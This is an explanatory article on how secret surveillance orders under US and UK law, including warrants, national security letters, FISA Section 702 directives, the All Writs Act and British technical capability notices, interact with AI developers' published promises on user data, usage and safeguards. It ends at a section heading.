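# Secret surveillance orders and the limits of AI developers' public safety commitments

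## What AI developers promise and what a secret order is

Companies that build large AI models publish rules on how customers may use them, how the company handles the text users enter, and what safety measures it applies. Governments can compel these companies to hand over information or help with surveillance, and can often forbid them to mention it. Secret legal process is a binding government demand that the recipient may not disclose, in whole or in part. The ban on disclosure is called a gag order, whether it comes from a statute, an agency official or a judge. Telephone and internet companies in the United States have received such demands for decades, and AI developers now hold the kinds of records that governments seek through them.

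Suppose a lab states on its website that nobody may use its model for mass domestic surveillance. Some months later, a federal official serves the lab with an order and a gag that forbids the lab from disclosing it. The order might ask for the name and payment details behind one account, or require the lab to help collect everything that specified foreign users type over the coming year. Or the official might want the lab to switch off a filter, and claim that the law lets the government require this. The agency, a few people at the lab and perhaps a judge would know about the order, but the affected users would not, at least while the gag lasted. The statement would stay on the website, and whether it was still true would depend on exactly what the lab had promised and what the order required.

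### Promises about data, use and the model

A promise about user data covers when a company will release the data and when it will tell the user. In its policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, promises to release content (the text and files that go into and come out of the service) to US law enforcement only on a valid warrant or its equivalent. A subpoena or court order is enough for other account information. OpenAI also promises to notify users before it discloses anything, "unless prohibited by law", and to notify them late if a ban on telling them has expired. It may withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as when notice could put someone in danger.

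The exception for legal prohibition covers every gag order. If a judge forbids a company to tell the user anything and it complies, it has kept this promise as written.

A user probably could not enforce the policy as a contract, since OpenAI wrote it "solely" for the use of police and other government representatives. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 does back the part about warrants. It bars providers from knowingly disclosing their customers' stored communications, with exceptions that include government compulsion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), a briefing by the research staff of the US Congress. Customers can sue a provider that discloses improperly, which helps if a company volunteers their data but does little if it obeys a valid order. No comparable statute backs the promise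 of notice, and OpenAI can rewrite that promise.

The courts also have not settled whether the 1986 Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, because courts have long treated a person's exchanges with a website as electronic communications, and a prompt and its answer are the contents of such a communication. A federal agent who sought a warrant against OpenAI cited the Act in the supporting affidavit, which suggests that the agent agreed, although Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. Other developers promise less. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asks only for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves open whether a subpoena would be enough to obtain a user's conversations.

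A use restriction is a developer's rule, in a public policy or a contract, on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, forbids users from tracking a person without consent by monitoring their movements, communications or associations, and it lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example. It also forbids using Claude to build or improve tools for such surveillance.

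Anthropic enforces these rules against its own users. Its staff watch for violations and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off an account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but that includes breaches of every kind, such as use from countries where the company does not offer its service. The policy is therefore a condition of access for customers, much like a contract term, while for everyone else it is a text that the company can change. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, had captured five versions by October. Anthropic promises to email customers about updates. It also reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the possible harms.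 Someone whom a customer tracked with Claude's help could complain to Anthropic, but the policy gives that person no evident right to make the company act.

Developers can also make promises about the model itself, specifically about which parts of the safety stack stay switched on. This stack is the set of classifiers, filters, monitoring and model training that a developer uses to enforce its use restrictions. Firm promises about it are hard to find. Anthropic's Usage Policy comes nearest, with the statement that the company's products include "real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs". The same passage offers adjusted safeguards to approved users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. This is closer to a description than a commitment. It sets no minimum level of protection, so a customer who found the filters weaker could not show that Anthropic had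 broken a promise in the policy.

A developer's reasons to honor a public statement of this kind are mostly reputational. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so a false claim about safeguards might carry some legal risk. But the Commission would first have to find out that the claim was false, and it is part of the same government that served the order.

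### Five forms of legal process

Five forms of US legal process matter most for a company that stores its customers' conversations. Two come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs foreign intelligence surveillance through US companies. The FISA Court, which approves that surveillance, usually meets in closed session with only the government present.

| Form | Who issues it | What it reaches | Normally secret? |
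|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An agency with statutory power, or prosecutors through a grand jury or trial | Account details such as name, length of service, network address and means of payment | Not by itself. The agency need not tell the customer, but the company may, unless a court forbids it |
| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Content, including prompts and responses, and account records | Not by itself, though a court can seal the warrant and gag the company |
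| National security letter (NSL) | A senior FBI official, without a judge | Subscriber details and transactional records, but no content | Usually, through a gag on the company |
| FISA order | The FISA Court, on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | An individual target's communications, content included | Yes, classified |
| Section 702 directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, under a yearly programme that the FISA Court approves | Communications of foreigners abroad, which the provider must help to collect | Yes, classified |

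The table simplifies the law on content. The text of the 1986 Act lets the government obtain some stored messages with a subpoena or a lesser court order if it notifies the customer, though it may delay the notice. A federal appeals court has since held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails, so the government needs a warrant to get them from a provider. Technology companies commonly insist on a warrant for content, and OpenAI's policy is to do the same.

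An agency's choice not to tell a customer about a demand for records also differs from a legal ban on the company telling them. The U.S. Code does not require an agency that obtains account records by subpoena to notify the customer, but the company can still do so unless the government has obtained a separate non-disclosure order. Many legal demands therefore go unseen by the person concerned without being secret in the sense used here, because the company is free to disclose them.

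The FBI can issue a national security letter without first going to a judge. Under the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, the FBI's Director, or a senior official the Director designates, certifies the request, and the provider must comply. OpenAI describes what the FBI receives as limited information about a user's identity, whereas a request under FISA can reach what the user wrote.

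Under FISA, Section 702 directives cover far more targets than individual orders do. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counts about 606 targets in 2025 under the FISA orders that require probable cause, and estimates 349,823 under Section 702. The numbers differ because a judge must find probable cause about the target of each individual order. Under Section 702, the judge approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, and the agencies then choose the targets.

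Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force did not lapse. The agencies can keep collecting under them until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), published while Congress was still debating renewal. A provider can challenge a directive before the FISA Court. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

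Even the court's yearly approval, which covers the whole programme rather than any single company, reaches the public late. Lawmakers and congressional aides disclosed that the court had issued one in March 2026. Two senior senators on the intelligence committee asked the government to declassify it within 15 days. The Congressional Research Service found that no such order appeared to have been released by late June.

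### What an order can require

How much an order conflicts with a published promise depends more on what the company has to do than on what the order is called.

A data demand is an order to hand over information that the company already holds. AI developers have received such orders. The FBI served a warrant on xAI and obtained a known suspect's prompts to Grok. In the OpenAI case, investigators instead knew certain prompts and responses and wanted the account behind them. Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find that account could probably list every account that had entered a given prompt. OpenAI's policy offers some protection, because it requires agencies to identify accounts unambiguously. But after Google began to comply with geofence warrants, which similarly ask for every device near a given place, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the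 US. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

A data demand can reach only the records a company has. The company has some control over what it records, but less once an agency asks it to preserve data. If an agency makes a valid request, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days, including records it might not otherwise have kept, and for another 90 days if the agency asks again.

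An assistance demand is an order to help with collection, for example by giving an agency access to equipment. It covers future communications, whereas a data demand mostly covers data that already exists. Section 702 directives are the main US example. The agencies choose a "selector", such as an email address or telephone number that a target uses, and the provider helps them collect the target's communications. For a chatbot company, the obvious selector would be the email address on the account.

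An engineering demand is an order to build, alter or withdraw a product or one of its safeguards. A lab might have to disable its monitoring for one customer, or train a version of the model that does not refuse certain requests. Nothing in the table was plainly written for this kind of demand, and it is where US law is least clear. It is also the only one of these demands that would directly undermine a promise about the model, since a lab can hand over conversations without changing its filters.

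### Orders, purchases and the people a promise binds

Governments also buy AI services and data. For example, agencies buy location records from data brokers, which requires no order. An agency that pays for Claude is subject to the same use restrictions as other customers, except where its contract changes them.

Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement because it would not make an exception to its policy for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials complained that the company used vague terms and enforced them selectively. Their complaint about the wording was fair, since the policy did not then define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement setting. OpenAI's rule at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of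 individuals", which Albergotti read as leaving room for monitoring that the law permits. The dispute was over the terms of a sale, as was Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon. In such a dispute, the seller can refuse, and the buyer can go to another supplier or complain to the press.

A company that receives an order can challenge it in court, but it can't cite its own usage policy as a legal ground for refusing. The policy also wasn't written for that situation. Anthropic's applies to anyone who "submits inputs" to its products, and an agency that serves a warrant doesn't submit any. It obtains the conversations and reads them with whatever software it chooses.

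In the hypothetical, the lab could hand over the conversations of a great many Americans while its ban on using the model for mass domestic surveillance remained literally true, because the ban was a rule for customers. Many readers of the website would have taken it as a broader assurance that talking to the model would not expose them to surveillance. That assurance would have to come from the lab's promises about user data, which make an exception for whatever the law prohibits the lab from revealing.

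An agency that obtains conversations by order does not also gain the right to have Claude search through them. For that it would normally need a contract, and any restrictions in the contract would apply. If an order instead required the lab to run its own model over its users' conversations and report what it finds, no customer would be breaking a rule, because the lab itself would be doing the surveillance.

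## Orders for data and for help with collection

A police investigator who wants a suspect's chatbot conversations will normally ask a judge for a search warrant. An intelligence agency that wants a foreigner's conversations abroad can use Section 702, under which no judge considers the individual user. The statutes are different, but both depend on how the law classifies the company that runs the chatbot, and the classifications overlap. An argument that protects users from having their conversations obtained with only a subpoena therefore also helps show that the lab must obey Section 702 directives.

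### Why a chat counts as a communication

The Stored Communications Act gives the contents of electronic communications more protection than account records. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, specialists in surveillance law, argue from the Act's legislative history that a chatbot prompt has contents "even if there is no second party or communicant", in a passage that Pfefferkorn quoted in a March 2026 lecture. Their argument responds to the possible objection that a communication needs two people, and that typing into a chatbot is more like using a calculator.

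Pfefferkorn's own argument rests on how courts treat websites. Judges have disagreed about which parts of a person's exchange with a website are contents, but they have counted search queries and text entered into online forms as contents. A prompt seems no different. The model's answer also qualifies, because the Act defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication.

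The Act applies to two kinds of company, which Congress defined in 1986. An electronic communication service lets users send or receive messages, and a remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. A chatbot company fits both definitions, since it exchanges messages with users and also stores and processes what they type. The affidavit for the OpenAI warrant cited the rules for both kinds and did not specify which applied. Salgado and Pell argue that AI companies are at least remote computing services. Pfefferkorn thinks the classification hardly matters, because investigators should get a warrant for the conversations in either case.

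If a lab were neither kind of company, the Act's ban on voluntary disclosure would not apply to it, and its users would have to rely on the Constitution and the lab's own policy for protection. The FBI's warrant to xAI might show whether the Bureau also thinks the Act covers chatbots, but the warrant was still under seal when Pfefferkorn gave the lecture.

### The ChatGPT warrant

In October 2025, Thomas Brewster of Forbes reported what he called the first known federal search warrant for user data from OpenAI. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, stresses the word "known". A court had kept this warrant under seal until shortly before Brewster's article, and others may still be sealed.

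The case concerned several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a federal law enforcement agency, had been chatting with the sites' administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The agent did not know who the administrator was, so the affidavit included the prompts and responses, and the warrant sought information about whoever had entered those prompts, including their other ChatGPT conversations, the names and addresses on the relevant accounts, and any payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by sending an Excel spreadsheet. Its contents are not public, but the government has since arrested a suspect.

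With a reverse warrant, investigators start with a piece of evidence, such as a search term, instead of a suspect, as they usually would. They then require a company to identify the people connected to it. Critics object that such warrants expose people there is no reason to suspect. If police request the names of everyone who searched for the address of a burned house, they may get the arsonist's name, but also those of party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Pfefferkorn considers the OpenAI warrant properly limited, because the affidavit tied a particular user to the sites and the long, specific responses made a false match very unlikely. Police might later seek every account that had entered a question about a topic such as abortion or a protest. Pfefferkorn expects years of litigation over such demands, however the Supreme Court rules on geofence warrants, since many lower courts read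 its last major decision on digital privacy narrowly.

A user who knows about a warrant can ask a court to throw it out. If a gag order stops the company from telling the user, only the company can object in time. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would object, and whether it has ever fought to have a gag order lifted.

A company can also protect users by not holding their data. When a grand jury subpoenaed the encrypted messaging app Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Signal cannot read its users' messages. A hosted chatbot's developer can't easily copy this design, because its servers have to read a prompt to answer it. But the developer can delete conversations sooner, which would limit what a warrant could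 reach.

OpenAI can also disclose data without an order. Its policy allows this if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is needed to prevent that harm. The requesting agency must explain why there is no time to obtain legal process, and OpenAI decides case by case.

### How Section 702 works

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write certifications for collection under Section 702, which describe the kinds of intelligence the agencies want but do not name targets. They attach procedures for choosing targets, limiting the collection and handling of information about Americans, and searching what the agencies have collected. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the FISA Court can approve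 the certifications and procedures for up to a year or order the government to fix any shortcomings.

Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute that campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there are four current certifications. They cover foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and certain international drug activity. Foreign intelligence includes information about the conduct of US foreign affairs, so an agency need not suspect a target of wrongdoing. A diplomat or a trade ministry official could be a target.

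Once the court has approved a certification, the government can serve directives on providers. Section 702 obliges a provider to give the government all "information, facilities, or assistance" necessary for the collection. "Facilities" can mean access to the provider's equipment, so a directive can require more than data. The provider must keep the collection secret and interfere as little as possible with the target's service. The government pays the provider for its help.

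The agencies then choose the targets themselves. Each target must be a foreigner they reasonably believe is outside the United States, and a significant purpose of the collection must be to obtain foreign intelligence. They also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages.

In "upstream" collection, the government has internet traffic scanned for selectors as it enters or leaves the country over the main cables. In "downstream" collection, also known as PRISM, the government sends selectors to a provider, which must turn over communications to or from them. Chatbot traffic is normally encrypted as it crosses the internet, and the lab's servers decrypt it, so readable chats are much easier to collect from a lab than from a cable.

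The words "to or from" limit what an agency can ask for. A prompt comes from the target and the model's answer goes to the target, so both seem to be covered. If another customer typed the target's email address into a prompt, that chat would only be *about* the target. Congress banned the collection of such communications in 2024, without exceptions. So a directive should not let an agency make a lab search all its users' prompts for mentions of a target, although investigators in a criminal case might seek something very similar with a reverse warrant.

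The FISA Court has 30 days to resolve a provider's challenge to a directive, Goitein says in McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), a report for National Public Radio. A provider that loses and still refuses to comply faces fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Yahoo fought a directive under the law that preceded Section 702, and lost in 2008. If a provider complies, the law protects it from lawsuits over the disclosure.

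These incentives all favor compliance. The provider also knows too little to raise some of the best objections. It could argue that a directive is unlawful or that the whole programme violates the Constitution, but it would struggle to argue that an agency chose the wrong person, because it receives an email address without the evidence behind the choice.

The last public figure for the volume of collection is from 2011, when the government gathered more than 250 million internet transactions a year. Goitein estimates that the annual total is now closer to a billion, based on the growth in the number of targets. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the amount collected per target has stayed about the same.

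### The 2024 change in who must help

Directives can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024, that term covered telephone companies, providers of the two kinds of service in the Stored Communications Act, other communication providers with access to communications, and the officers, employees and agents of all of these.

In 2022 the FISA Court ruled against the government, holding that a company did not meet that definition. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals, agreed in 2023 and noted that Congress could broaden the definition. The government blacked out the company's name and business in the published opinions, but The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the dispute was about a data center.

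Congress changed the definition that month, in the act that renewed Section 702 for two years. The new definition also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The company need not be in the communications business or have access to the messages themselves. Congress also added "custodian" to the list of people who count as providers. It excluded dwellings, community facilities, places that serve food, and public accommodation such as hotels. Without these exclusions, the clause could have covered a café with a Wi-Fi router.

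Goitein told the Senate that the new wording lets the government compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". Read literally, it covers many businesses that only look after someone else's equipment. The Justice Department responded in April 2024 that it would apply the wording only to the type of company involved in the court case. That type is classified, so outsiders can't check whether the department has kept that commitment. A later administration could also read the clause more broadly without a new law.

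Attempts to narrow the definition have failed so far. When lawmakers agreed on an annual defense bill at the end of 2024, a writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that the next chance to roll back the expansion would come in 2025. A Senate bill in the current Congress, S. 3893, would narrow the definition and require a warrant for searches of Americans' data, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania defended Section 702 and dismissed two of this year's reform bills as repackaged versions of proposals Congress has already rejected. But a proposal's age isn't an argument against it, and the criticism doesn't settle whether the government needs such a broad definition.

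### Which AI businesses the definition covers

A company that runs its own chatbot probably fell within the definition even before 2024. FISA takes its definitions of the two kinds of service from the same part of federal law as the Stored Communications Act. If Pfefferkorn is right that chatbot companies provide one or both, the government can serve them with directives. A lab could dispute this in the FISA Court, but it would be arguing against the classification that requires police to get a warrant for its users' chats.

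Many labs also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send prompts to the model. The lab still processes text for its customers, so it probably counts as a remote computing service if it sells to the public. But it may not know who typed a given prompt. If a target uses a travel app built on a US model, the lab's records might show only the app company's account, so a search for the target's email address would find nothing. The app company would know the address, and the agency could serve that company with a directive instead if it is American.

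If the app company is foreign, an agency might be able to target the company itself, since FISA's definition of a person includes corporations. The selector could then be the company's account with the lab. That account would carry the prompts of everyone who used the app, possibly including Americans. Public descriptions of the law don't make clear whether the targeting procedures would allow this.

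The 2024 change matters most for data centers. A firm that rents out space, power and network connections may have no communications customers of its own, and the courts seem to have held that roughly this kind of business fell outside the old definition. The new wording appears to cover such a firm because it has access to equipment that stores and transmits communications, and none of the exclusions applies.

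An agency could therefore bypass a lab that rents its computers by serving the owner of the building with a directive and a gag. The lab might never find out, and could truthfully say that it had received no order while the government collected its users' chats. How much the agency could read would depend on how well the lab had encrypted its data and protected its machines.

### After the repeal

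Section 702's automatic repeal took effect on 12 June 2026, but a transition clause kept existing directives in force. The clause also preserved providers' protection from lawsuits, so a provider cannot cite the risk of being sued by its customers as a reason to stop complying.

The Brennan Center calculates the end date as 17 March 2027. That is one year after the FISA Court's latest opinion and order, which Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) dates to 17 March 2026. The Justice Department took a similar view of the law in April 2024, when renewal was also in doubt. Demand Progress (2026), a group that campaigns for surveillance reform, quotes a letter in which the department accepted that newly approved certifications would ordinarily let it compel companies to cooperate into 2025.

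Some lawmakers still worried that a company would stop cooperating while it challenged the point in court. People on both sides of the debate told McDaniel that such a challenge would probably fail. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have avoided, though he did not consider the lapse a "horrific risk".

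The law is less clear for a lab that received its first directive after 12 June. The transition clause clearly preserves directives that were already in force, but the lab could argue that a repealed law cannot support a new directive. The government would probably reply that the March authorization is still in effect and that serving directives is part of carrying it out. The government seems to have the better argument, but the FISA Court's 2008 ruling does not settle the question because it concerned a directive issued before the law expired.

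If Congress does not renew Section 702, the agencies will generally have to apply to the FISA Court for each target after March. An application must identify or describe the target and give the facts that make the target a foreign power or its agent. A lab would then have fewer users under surveillance, and a judge would decide on each one. The Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap, if necessary. Such an order would not by itself legally require companies to help or give them immunity, as Section 702 does.

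Supporters of renewal hope to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, has described the plan openly, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants renewal before the new Congress meets. He expects waiting to produce "a very different 702", because Democrats won both chambers in November and many of them want reforms.

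Opponents want to wait for the same reason. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from the group and 26 others against using the defense bill. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill, and the anoni.net community's account of 4 December reported no decision since.

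The main reform under discussion, a warrant requirement, would do little for a lab that has to answer a directive. It would apply when the FBI or another agency searches for an American's communications in data it already holds, so the lab would still have to hand over the same chats. A narrower definition of "provider" would make more difference, though mainly to data centers and landlords.

### One user's chats, from selection to delivery

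Suppose a procurement official in a foreign energy ministry uses a US chatbot to draft letters. The official signed up with a personal email address and sometimes pastes in messages from an American supplier. The lab behind the chatbot has already received a directive.

| Step | What happens | What the lab sees | What the lab is not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The FISA Court approves the category of foreign governments and the procedures | Nothing at this stage | Whom the agencies have in mind |
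| Directive | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence order the lab to assist | The directive and its duties | Which users it will affect |
| Target selection | An agency decides that the official is a foreigner abroad who probably has useful information | Nothing | The reasons and the evidence |
| Selector | The agency sends the lab the official's email address | The address, and through it the account | Why this person matters |
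| Delivery | The lab hands over prompts and answers from the account | Everything it delivers | Which parts interest the agency |
| Later use | The agency stores the chats, searches them and may share them | Nothing | Who reads them, and what follows |

Under this kind of order, the lab knows which account the agency wants. Its staff could read the chats and guess at the reason, but they could not tell whether they were right. The agency might want older conversations as well as new ones. According to the anoni.net community, Apple lists stored photos, emails and device backups among the things a FISA order can require, and a saved chat history is not obviously different.

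The lab's own safeguards might complicate the collection. If the official asked detailed questions about reactor parts, a classifier could flag the account, and an employee who didn't know about the directive might ban it. Under Section 702, a provider assisting the government must disturb the target's service as little as possible. It is unclear whether this requirement would stop the lab from enforcing its ordinary rules against the target.

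The agency would receive the supplier's messages along with everything else. If the FBI received the chats, it could search them for the supplier's name without a warrant. It would normally need approval from a supervisor or a government attorney, and it usually could not search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime. The FBI counted 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, compared with 119,383 in 2022. Goitein cautions that the FBI failed to track searches made with one of its tools, so the real numbers for recent years may be higher.

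The official's country might also matter. OpenAI serves most users through a US company but serves those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish one. Under its policy, foreign governments are supposed to approach the Irish company through diplomatic or similar channels. The policy does not explain what would happen if the US government served a Section 702 directive on the American company for a European user's chats.

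For a user elsewhere, OpenAI promises to release content to law enforcement only on "a valid warrant or equivalent". A directive is not a warrant, since no judge has considered the particular user. OpenAI could treat it as an equivalent, or conclude that an intelligence agency's demand is not a law enforcement request. Under either reading, it could deliver the official's chats without breaking the promise as written.

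## Orders to change or withdraw a product

An engineering demand could change the chatbot or take it off the market, unlike a demand for the energy official's chats. No US statute is plainly written for engineering demands. The closest precedents involve telephones, email and locked iPhones, and most of those disputes ended before a higher court could decide the main question.

### The All Writs Act

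When no specific law covers the help that investigators want, federal prosecutors can turn to the All Writs Act of 1789. It lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction, if the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The order must support an existing case or warrant, and a court can't use the Act to get around a statute that already deals with the matter.

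In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court explained when a court can use the Act to make an outside company help. FBI agents investigating an illegal gambling business had a court's permission to install pen registers, which record the numbers dialed from a telephone. The telephone company refused to lease the agents the spare lines they needed to attach the devices without the suspects noticing. The Court held, by five votes to four on this point, that a judge could order the company to help.

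The majority considered how close the company was to the case, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI needed the help. The suspects were using the company's lines, and the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. The burden was light because the company regularly used pen registers and the government would pay the company for its help. The FBI had searched for another place to attach the devices and found none. The Court called the help "meager" and did not say how much more a judge could demand.

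### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work. Agents had a warrant to search it and the consent of the county that owned it, but they didn't have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple could restrict the software to that one phone and keep it on Apple's premises.

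This is the closest US precedent for an order to alter a model, because Apple would have had to remove protections that it had added on purpose. Apple asked the judge to withdraw the order, and the two sides argued over the same three considerations:

| Consideration | The government's argument | Apple's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Apple wrote the phone's software, and the phone would accept only software that Apple had signed | It had merely made and sold the phone, and had no connection to the crime |
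| Burden | Apple writes software every day and could easily spare the staff | The work would take six to ten people up to four weeks, and more such orders would follow |
| Necessity | Only Apple could get the FBI into the phone | The FBI had not shown that it had tried other agencies |

During this dispute, a magistrate judge in New York, James Orenstein, refused a similar request in a drug case. Orenstein reasoned that Congress had considered the subject and not given the government this power. A 1994 law requires telephone carriers to ensure that the government can wiretap their networks, but it exempts "information services" and does not let law enforcement dictate how companies design their systems. Orenstein also decided all three considerations in Apple's favor, even though the phone ran older software and Apple could have bypassed its lock without writing a new system.

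Neither case reached an appeals court. The day before the San Bernardino hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. The method worked, so the government withdrew its request. In New York, someone supplied the passcode and the government dropped its challenge to the ruling. One judge had therefore issued an order before hearing from Apple, and another had refused to issue one. Neither decision binds other courts. The FBI's success in San Bernardino also weakened its claim that it had needed Apple's help.

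### Lavabit's keys and Yahoo's scanner

Apple could make its case to the public because the California order was not secret, but Ladar Levison, who ran a small encrypted email service called Lavabit, had to argue under seal. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data about one customer's messages, such as their senders and recipients. The customer was almost certainly Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Lavabit's encryption would have hidden this data from a government device on its network, so the government demanded the private keys that protected the connections of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users.

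Levison offered to write code for $3,500 that would extract only the one customer's data. Prosecutors declined, partly because they wanted the data in real time. Levison then supplied the keys as 11 pages of tiny print, and the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until the FBI had them in usable form. Two days later Levison handed over the keys and closed the service, telling users that he could not legally explain why. The court unsealed many of the documents that October.

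A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 but did not decide whether the government could demand the keys, because it held that Lavabit had not properly raised its main objections in the lower court. Levison had attended an early hearing without a lawyer, and a small company that has to contest an unfamiliar order in secret within weeks can easily fail to raise its objections properly.

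The public learned of the order to Yahoo from leaks. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for a set of characters that US intelligence was looking for. Menn's sources said Yahoo's leaders had not told the company's security team, which found the program and at first suspected hackers. The security chief then resigned. The New York Times reported that Yahoo had adapted its existing filter for spam and child abuse images to comply with an order from the FISA Court.

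Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". This present-tense denial did not rule out earlier scanning. Neither Yahoo nor the government has published the order, so it is a poor guide to what the law allows. But if the reports are right, Yahoo changed a system that examined everyone's messages, and users did not notice. A lab whose classifiers already check every prompt could make a similar change by adding one category to what they check for.

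### Britain's notice to Apple

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly allows the Home Secretary to serve a company with a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and investigators still need separate authority to obtain anyone's data. The campaign group Liberty (2026), which is challenging the power in court, points out that the law forbids companies to reveal that they have received a notice.

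In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice about its iCloud storage service. The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a user's data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even if it receives a warrant. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that if the notice was the reason, the law prohibited Apple from saying so.

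Observers disagree about whether Apple obeyed. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* described the withdrawal as an alternative to complying, while Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thought Apple had "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. The government has since said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators, which supports Martin's reading. But Apple has not yet cut off people in Britain who had already turned the feature on, and as of November 2026 it had set no deadline for them to turn it off.

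Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The first hearing, in March 2025, was private, and the tribunal did not name the parties. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in its judgment of 7 April, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Meanwhile, US officials objected that the notice could expose Americans' data. The government reportedly withdrew it and issued another covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case in October 2025. Apple filed a second complaint in 2026, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

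Ministers still would not confirm that any notice existed. In February 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld the Home Office's refusal to confirm this in response to a freedom of information request (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The decision relied on an exemption for information related to the security agencies, which does not require the government to show that disclosure would do harm.

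The tribunal did consider whether disclosure would cause harm. On 19 November, it confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that officials had authorized briefings to The Times and the Financial Times, so hostile actors would learn little new from official confirmation. Because this reasoning depends on the leaks, a company whose notice had stayed out of the press would have a much weaker argument for disclosure.

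The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires. The parties expect to agree on arrangements for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

The Act defines telecommunications services broadly enough that a chatbot may well count as one. If so, a notice could stop a lab from adopting encryption that would prevent it from reading its users' chats. It is harder to see how a notice could make a lab stop its model from refusing requests, because the power exists to help investigators obtain communications and data, and a model that answers more questions would not normally help with that.

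### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

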